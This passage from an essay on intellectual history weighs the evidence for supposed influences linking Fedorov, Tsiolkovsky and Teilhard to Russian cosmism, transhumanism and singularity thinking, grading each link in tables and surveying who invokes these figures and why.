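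The dates also count against the story, because Tsiolkovsky published his main paper on rockets in 1903, before Fedorov's first volume came out. He probably learned about Fedorov later. His family told a biographer that he had read about Fedorov in magazines as an adult, and a journalist recalled him saying that he heard of the common task about ten years after its publication. Fedorov could therefore have influenced the philosophical pamphlets that Tsiolkovsky published from 1914 onwards, in which he promised humanity an immortal life in space. But Tsiolkovsky's idea of immortality differed from Fedorov's. He thought that death was an illusion because the living atoms that make us up never perish, so nobody needed to be resurrected. Siddiqi traces this philosophy to the German scientists Gustav Fechner and Ernst Haeckel and the occultist Helena Blavatsky, among others.

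The engineers had other sources. Sergei Korolev, who led the team that built Sputnik, read the popular science writer Yakov Perelman and corresponded with him. Valentin Glushko, who designed the engines for Gagarin's rocket, said that one of Perelman's books had sent him in the right direction. Siddiqi found no evidence that any of the leading space enthusiasts of the 1920s drew on Fedorov. They might have kept quiet about a religious thinker under Soviet rule, but that would not explain why, as Siddiqi reports, none of the hundreds of memoirs about the space programme from the 1990s contains any hint of a mystical inspiration, though many are harshly critical of the Soviet state.

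Fedorov had a few Soviet readers, but they did not build rockets. The novelist Maxim Gorky admired him, and a small circle around the poet Aleksandr Gorsky kept his teaching alive in Moscow. In 1928 the newspaper *Izvestia* marked the supposed centenary of his birth.

### How Fedorov became a "cosmist"

Neither Fedorov nor Tsiolkovsky called himself a cosmist. The grouping began to form in the late 1960s, and Teilhard was part of it from the start. A Soviet publisher had published *The Phenomenon of Man* in a small edition in 1965. Three years later the writer Igor Zabelin published an article on what humanity is for that drew on Fedorov, Vernadsky, Tsiolkovsky and Teilhard. Two Communist Party philosophers replied that the question was meaningless.

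Soviet readers got only part of each man's work. The 1965 translation of Teilhard and its second edition in 1987 both left out his last chapter, on Christianity. Gacheva notes that the chapter appeared in Russian only in 1992. In 1979 an anthology of utopian writing printed a few pages of Fedorov, including a passage on the need to go into space. A hostile critic compared the passage with the original and found that the editor had cut 44 of the 57 lines, all about the religious reasons for going. These cuts made both men look more secular than they were, and therefore more alike.

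Siddiqi traces the phrase "Russian cosmism" to about 1970, when it appeared in an encyclopedia article on Vernadsky. Semenova began publishing on Fedorov in 1977, and her edition of his writings came out in 1982 with an announced print run of 50,000. Some copies were already in the shops when senior officials objected that Fedorov was a "religious-conservative utopian". The authorities seized the copies they could find and put them in restricted library collections. Hagemeister remarks that the campaign publicized the book, and copies soon sold for high prices on the black market.

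During perestroika, Mikhail Gorbachev's reform programme of the late 1980s, the state began to rehabilitate non-Marxist Russian philosophers. In May 1988 a two-day public conference in Borovsk, near Moscow, presented Fedorov's work as closely connected with "Russian cosmism". The literature on cosmism grew rapidly in the 1990s.

Hagemeister, who watched much of this happen, argued that cosmism was a constructed tradition. Its supporters presented it as a unique product of the Russian spirit that could save the world. He thought the label made it harder to see what each thinker had written, and that cosmism was largely a Russian version of the New Age thinking then popular in English-speaking countries. Siddiqi agrees and calls it an "invented tradition". He objects that its historians treat similarities between separate writers as proof of an active movement.

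Other scholars defend the grouping. Young, in *The Russian Cosmists* (2012), includes Solovyov, Bulgakov, Berdyaev and the priest Pavel Florensky as religious cosmists, and notes that all four had a strong interest in Fedorov. Gacheva instead borrows an argument from the philosopher Vladimir Ern, who held that Russian thinkers with no contact with one another could still be akin because they drew on the same spiritual source in eastern Christianity.

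Young's argument holds for the religious thinkers, since Solovyov knew Fedorov and Bulgakov wrote a detailed critique of him. It does not hold for Vernadsky, and barely does for Tsiolkovsky. Ern's argument is harder to assess, because a kinship that doesn't depend on contact can't be checked against documents. Gacheva also extends it to Teilhard, arguing that humanity as a whole has an inner unity. But if this kinship includes a French Jesuit, there is little reason to call it Russian.

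"Russian cosmism" is a reasonable name for a set of similar ideas and for the late Soviet movement that took it up, but it is misleading when used to mean a school that Fedorov founded.

The table grades each link on this evidence.

| Link | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fedorov to Teilhard | Unsupported | Only a reported meeting between Teilhard and Berdyaev |
| Fedorov to Vernadsky | Unsupported | Vernadsky had probably never heard of him |
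| Le Roy and Teilhard to Vernadsky | Documented | Vernadsky credited them with the noosphere |
| Teilhard to Huxley | Friendship documented, influence plausible | Huxley's introduction and the dates of "trans-humanity" and "transhumanism" |
| Teilhard to Barrow and Tipler | Documented | They discussed him and used his term |
| Barrow and Tipler to Moravec | Documented | Steinhart's account of Moravec's books |
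| Teilhard to Kurzweil | Plausible | Similar ideas |
| Fedorov to Tipler | Unsupported | A shared aim, but no established citation |
| Fedorov to Tsiolkovsky's rocketry | Unsupported | The dates, and his debt to Verne |
| Fedorov to Tsiolkovsky's philosophy | Plausible | Second-hand reports that he knew of the common task |
| Fedorov to Soviet rocket engineers | Unsupported | They named other sources |
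| Fedorov to Solovyov and Bulgakov | Documented | Personal contact and a published critique |

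## How histories of transhumanism and the singularity use them

An early statement of a similar idea is often enough for a historian to call someone a forerunner, even without evidence that anybody learned from him. Bostrom (2005), a philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, applies this loose standard in much of *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. He starts with the Epic of Gilgamesh and passes through Francis Bacon and the Marquis de Condorcet to the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, who in 1923 predicted genetic improvement and artificial wombs. He also includes Benjamin Franklin, who wished he could be preserved in a cask of Madeira with a few friends and revived a hundred years later.

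Bostrom does not name Fedorov, who has a better claim to be a forerunner of transhumanism than Franklin or Condorcet. Condorcet expected medicine to keep lengthening life but conceded that nobody would become immortal. Bostrom sets Nietzsche aside because the "overman" was about personal growth and not technology, but that reason would not exclude Fedorov. Probably few English-speaking transhumanists knew of him. According to e-flux's *No Man's Space*, translations of his work appeared in the 1990s, but Russian cosmism remained a niche topic until the end of the 2000s. Bostrom also wanted to root transhumanism in "rational humanism", and he writes that the World Transhumanist Association was meant to make it academically respectable and free it from "cultishness", an aim that Fedorov's plan to collect the dust of the dead would not have helped.

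In his one sentence on Teilhard, Bostrom traces an "eschatological" version of the singularity, concerned with the final state of the world, from Teilhard to Tipler. He adds that these ideas "have not caught on either among transhumanists or the larger scientific community". Steinhart complained that Bostrom mentions Teilhard "only in passing", and holds that many transhumanists took up these ideas, some without knowing it.

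Both can be right, because they concern different ideas. Few transhumanists have believed in an Omega Point. Many believe that evolution leads to greater intelligence, but so many other people have believed this that we can infer little about where any one transhumanist got the idea.

### Was Teilhard the first to discuss a singularity?

Steinhart bases his "almost certainly" claim about Teilhard mainly on a few passages about machines. In *The Formation of the Noosphere*, Teilhard wrote that the world's machines "tend to form a single, vast organized mechanism" and that they had begun to act on one another, "accelerating and multiplying their own growth". He admired "those astonishing electronic computers", which relieved people of tedious work and made thought faster, and he expected them to revolutionize research. The essay came out in January 1947, less than a year after the public unveiling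 of ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. In *The Phenomenon of Man* he added that people might soon control heredity, so that "Thought might artificially perfect the thinking instrument itself".

Whether this amounts to a singularity depends on the definition. Bostrom credits the statistician I. J. Good with first clearly stating, in 1965, the version most people now mean. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would therefore design better machines than they could, and those machines would design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence "far behind".

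Teilhard described self-reinforcing growth, but unlike Good, he did not hand the design work to a machine. In his account, computers help researchers, and the "super-Brain" he saw forming is a network of people and their instruments that leaves nobody behind.

"Singularity" also has a looser sense, in which technical change speeds up until human life cannot go on as before. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of such a singularity in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958, eleven years after Teilhard's essay. But the American historian Henry Adams had calculated in 1909 that accelerating human thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921 or, on other assumptions, in 2025. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler had argued that machines were evolving quickly enough to succeed humans as rulers of the Earth. "Almost certainly the first" is therefore too strong, though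 Teilhard was among the first to give electronic computers a part in such a story.

Steinhart's own paper also undercuts the claim. He says in the abstract that Teilhard discussed technology accelerating to a Singularity, but in the body he separates two events. The first is the merging of humanity with its technology, which resembles the Singularity that Kurzweil predicts. Teilhard called this the birth of the noosphere and expected history to continue after it. The second is the critical point, which Steinhart calls "the Teilhardian Singularity" and which Teilhard identified with the return of Christ. Teilhard wrote that the spark of this event could pass only "between Heaven and a Mankind" that had grown up enough to receive it. Human progress is therefore necessary for the critical point but not sufficient, whereas Kurzweil's Singularity needs only people and machines.

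In the abstract, Steinhart also says that Teilhard discussed the spread of human intelligence into the universe. Teilhard did once write that "we may perhaps move to Venus", but Steinhart acknowledges later in the paper that Teilhard considered physical expansion a dead end.

Much of the remaining likeness depends on Steinhart's decision to replace "consciousness" with "computation". He measures a thing's complexity by the computing work needed to simulate it, and he calls one computer more powerful than another if it can simulate the other but not the reverse. Teilhard's law that complexity and consciousness rise together then becomes a law that complex systems and powerful computers appear together. With this change, Steinhart no longer has to credit atoms with faint minds, a view he considers obsolete. But he also loses Teilhard's reason for caring about the process, which was that it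 produced persons who could love one another, because a more powerful computer need not be able to love.

The substitution goes furthest in Steinhart's account of the resurrection, which describes a process Teilhard did not propose. Steinhart treats the soul as the program that runs a body and interprets the spiritual realm beyond the critical point as a network of infinitely powerful computers that is physical but not made of matter. In this account, the dead return when the network runs their programs again.

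Steinhart then argues that if humanity dies out before reaching that stage, some other civilisation will probably reach it and will be able to simulate every lesser civilisation. It will also have an obligation to do so, partly ethical and partly out of a desire to know everything. If it respects the obligation, it will bring us back. He takes the obligation from Tipler and does not name Fedorov, although a duty to restore the dead is much closer to Fedorov than to anything in Teilhard. The resemblance is only partial, because Fedorov assigns the duty to the children of the dead, who owe them their lives, and Steinhart assigns it to strangers with no such debt.

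### What Fedorov offers a history of machine intelligence

Fedorov has little to offer such a history. He wanted to unite human minds and set them to work, and he did not imagine a machine that could think for them. Even his method for finding the dead relied on family ties. Genovese's *The Enchanted Biopolitics of Dark Cosmism* quotes a short essay in which Fedorov supposed that the particles of the dead vibrate too faintly for existing microphones to detect, but that particles in the bodies of their living relatives shudder in response.

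I. J. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Fedorov would have had reason to object to that prospect even if the machine could raise the dead. He criticized Christians for waiting for resurrection instead of working to bring it about, and people who left the work to a machine would also be waiting.

Fedorov belongs in a history of the ambitions that people now attach to intelligent machines, such as abolishing death and governing nature. But the singularity is an idea about how to achieve such ambitions, and someone can share the ambitions without sharing that idea.

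### Do Bacon, Fedorov and Teilhard make a tradition?

The theologian Michael Burdett places Fedorov and Teilhard in one history, along with Bacon, in a chapter for *Transhumanism and Transcendence*, Ronald Cole-Turner's collection of mostly theological essays. Bardziński (2015), in *Between Bioconservatism and transhumanism*, quotes Burdett's conclusion that "there is a tradition within Christian history" that does not regard technological enhancement "as a particular problem". Burdett gives a different reason for each thinker. Bacon expected the new science to lessen the effects of the Fall and restore human dominion over the world. Fedorov thought death was the ultimate enemy and that Christians should fight it by technological resurrection. Teilhard thought each biological step brought humanity nearer to the cosmic Christ.

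The three examples support Burdett's modest conclusion. They are devout enthusiasts for enhancement from English Protestant, Russian Orthodox and French Catholic backgrounds. Even one would refute the common assumption that any serious Christian must reject transhumanism, and three show that Christian support for enhancement has recurred. Bardziński notes, however, that the Catholic Church generally rejects transhumanism.

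Bardziński makes a larger claim, that the chapter proves the three "may be seen as a historical Christian foundation for modern transhumanism". That would require evidence that they influenced transhumanism, and only Teilhard has a well-documented link to a writer whom transhumanists read. As far as anyone knows, Teilhard did not learn from Fedorov either. Burdett found something closer to a recurring Christian answer than to a "tradition", which usually implies that people handed something on. The Latecomer's *Uncommon Tasks* suggests that the answer might recur without any contact because Christians already know how history is supposed to end, so they are free to keep inventing new routes to that ending.

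Bacon, Teilhard and Fedorov also approved of technology for purposes that are hard to reconcile. Bacon wanted to recover something humanity had lost, while Teilhard looked ahead to a state that had never existed. Fedorov wanted both, since he meant to bring back all the dead and give them better bodies. Someone who shared Bacon's hope could consistently reject Teilhard's and Fedorov's.

Bacon also appears in Bostrom's history, as a founder of rational humanism who wanted science to achieve "all things possible". Bacon was a Christian who recommended experiment. Bostrom emphasises his support for experiment and treats him as a source of secular transhumanism, while Burdett emphasises his Christianity and treats him as a source of Christian transhumanism.

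Other contributors to Cole-Turner's book are less welcoming. Brent Waters compares transhumanism to two ancient heresies, the Manichean contempt for the material body and the Pelagian belief that people can perfect themselves. The Manichean charge doesn't fit Fedorov, who valued the body highly, but his Orthodox critics came close to making the Pelagian one. The Manichean charge fits Teilhard better, because he let the mind leave matter behind, but he was no Pelagian, since he relied on God to complete the process. David Grumett finds seven ideas that Teilhard shares with modern transhumanists, but argues that Teilhard did not approve of every invention. Teilhard's vision of God's purpose gives Christians a standard for judging technology, and some technologies may not meet it.

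### Cosmism in Silicon Valley

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on the beliefs behind the race to build artificial general intelligence. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL, in which the C stands for cosmism. The others are transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, presents the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which traces the values behind much of the race to Anglo-American eugenics.

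Histories of transhumanism and the singularity mostly use "cosmism" for something other than Fedorov's ideas. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* ties the term to a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. An interview in Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) distinguishes Goertzel's cosmism from the original, which was about colonising space and bodily resurrection. It describes Goertzel's version as "just transhumanism plus some other ideas", chiefly that people should go on to re-engineer the whole universe.

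Goertzel himself claims descent from the Russian cosmists. According to the publisher's description of his *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), Tsiolkovsky and other Russian cosmists introduced the term "cosmism" around 1900, and the book gives it "a new twist". The attribution is mistaken, since Soviet writers invented the grouping only about forty years before Goertzel's book.

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, doubts that the acronym explains much and treats cosmism as nearly a synonym for extropianism, the Californian transhumanism that Max More founded around 1990 on principles such as "boundless expansion". If Brennan is right, Gebru and Torres could drop cosmism from the acronym without weakening their argument. Fedorov fits poorly as a forerunner of a eugenic ideology in any case, because he wanted to resurrect every human being, without selection. Teilhard, who called for eugenics, would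 support their thesis better.

Genovese connects Fedorov with Silicon Valley more directly, but is inconsistent about how. Genovese first promises to show that Fedorov's ideas "motivate much of our techno-capitalist present", but two pages later says that the chapter will not claim "a direct connection" between Fedorov and American capitalists. That leaves a set of similarities, some of them interesting. The Bolshevik Aleksandr Bogdanov, whom Genovese counts as a cosmist, imagined a communist society on Mars where young and old exchange blood to stay healthy. He tried such exchanges on himself and died in 1928 after one with a sick student, who recovered. An American company called Ambrosia later charged $8,000 to $12,000 for infusions of young blood. Genovese points out that the company inverted Bogdanov's idea by selling blood, which he had wanted comrades to give each other. The comparison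 includes no evidence that Ambrosia's founders had read Bogdanov.

Gelland (2023), in *A New Cosmist Moment*, uses the cosmists as a warning. They dreamed of resurrection and immortality, and the Soviet state absorbed their visions into its own ideology. Gelland thinks the same is happening to today's technological utopians. The argument depends on an analogy rather than on influence, so it works even if these utopians have never heard of Fedorov.

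### Popular genealogies

In 2011 the science fiction writer Charles Stross wrote a blog post about Fedorov, which Boing Boing (2011) shared with a much larger audience. Stross, whose novel *Accelerando* follows a family through a singularity, summarised Fedorov's common task and asked whether transhumanism was a secular theory or a "bizarre off-shoot of Russian Orthodox Christianity", and whether the answer should affect our view of its validity.

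Descent from Fedorov shouldn't much affect the case for transhumanism, because if people can slow ageing, they can do so whatever he believed. It would count more against transhumanists who claim that their hopes come from science alone. But Stross would need evidence of descent to call the movement an offshoot, and for English-speaking transhumanism there is almost none before the 1990s.

Religious transhumanists have the opposite purpose and want Fedorov as an ancestor. Giulio Prisco, an Italian writer who promotes a revived cosmism, calls him "the originator of the concept of technological resurrection" in Turing Church's *Nikolai Fedorov and technological resurrection, revisited*. Prisco says he spent decades reading about Fedorov before he read Fedorov's own words, in the French translation of 2021.

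Lincoln Cannon helped found the Mormon Transhumanist Association, whose collection of quotations on resurrection includes Fedorov. Mormons have a particular reason to like Fedorov, because they already perform baptisms for dead ancestors and so are used to the idea that the living have work to do for the dead.

Among popular writers, the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn links Fedorov and Teilhard most closely. She lost her evangelical faith, became absorbed in Kurzweil's books and later recognised much of that faith in them. In a 2017 article for the *Guardian*, she described Fedorov's hope that people would direct evolution towards the resurrection, and wrote that Teilhard carried this theory into the twentieth century. The two men's hopes were similar and Fedorov's came first, but readers will naturally take her wording to mean that Teilhard got the theory from Fedorov, and there is no evidence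 that he did.

| Writer | Whom the writer discusses | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Teilhard, in one sentence | To give transhumanism rationalist roots |
| Steinhart | Teilhard | To help transhumanists find Christian allies |
| Burdett | Both, compared with Bacon | To show that Christians can accept enhancement |
| O'Gieblyn | Both, one after the other | To bring out the Christian past of a secular movement |
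| Stross | Fedorov | To question how secular transhumanism is |
| Prisco | Fedorov | To give technological resurrection a founder |
| Genovese | Fedorov | To criticise Silicon Valley |

Steinhart is unusually frank about his purpose. In 2008 he warned that conservative Christians had enough power to "effectively shut transhumanism down in the West", and he recommended Teilhard as a way to make friends among liberal Christians.

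### What the borrowers leave out

The theologian Oliver Dürr objects that transhumanists read Fedorov selectively, keeping the conquest of death but dropping the duty to the dead. The omission is serious because Fedorov condemned immortality for the living alone. The objection applies most clearly to people who cite him in support of longer lives or settlements in space. It applies less to Prisco, who still wants to resurrect everyone, but even he describes the project as engineering for "future generations". Fedorov thought the living owed it to the dead and had to begin now. Mormon transhumanists come closest to keeping the duty, though they get it from their own church.

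Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, makes a similar complaint about Teilhard. She argues that he wanted technology to deepen biological life, while many transhumanists want to escape it. She is right that he did not propose moving minds into computers. He thought machines would draw living people closer together, and he hoped genetics would improve their bodies. Streeter's *Transhumanism* presents Delio's thought as an alternative to narrower views of human enhancement.

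But this describes only the period before the critical point. Teilhard called what happens at that point "dematerialization", and Steinhart quotes his prediction that humanity will "break through the material framework of Time and Space". That is hard to read as a deepening of biological life. Transhumanists who want to leave the body can find support in Teilhard, if they also accept that God completes the process.

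In The Conversation's *Russian cosmism*, Juliette Faure describes how the Izborsky Club, a group of conservative Russian nationalist intellectuals, sets cosmism against Western transhumanism instead of treating it as a forerunner. Members of the club say that Lenin's dream of an industrial utopia took its basic meaning from the "doctrine of the Russian Cosmists". This lets them fit the tsars, the Orthodox Church and the Soviet Union into one national story, which suits the Putin government's claim that Russia has a continuous history of more than a thousand years. They also want to combine modern science with political traditionalism, and offer cosmism to other countries as an alternative to Western ideas of modernisation.

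The claim about Lenin is poor history, since Fedorov had so few readers in the early Soviet Union. The claim that cosmism and transhumanism are opposites is slightly better supported. Fedorov put kinship and common duty above individual choice, while the Transhumanist Declaration that Bostrom reprints favours "wide personal choice" in the use of enhancements. But Fedorov meant his project for all humanity, and wanted it to end the divisions between peoples that nationalists depend on.

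The anthropologist Anya Bernstein studied how Russians use Fedorov's ideas in practice. For *The Future of Immortality* (2019), she did fieldwork among people who hope to defeat death, including religious followers of Fedorov and the customers and staff of a cryonics company, which freezes the dead in the hope that later doctors can revive them. Fedorov influences these circles directly, since people can read him in Russian and argue about what he would have wanted. Cryonics is a hard case for them. It treats death as a technical problem and keeps the body for a future resurrection, as he might have wished, but it can do nothing for those who died before anyone could freeze them, who are nearly all of the people he wanted to bring back.
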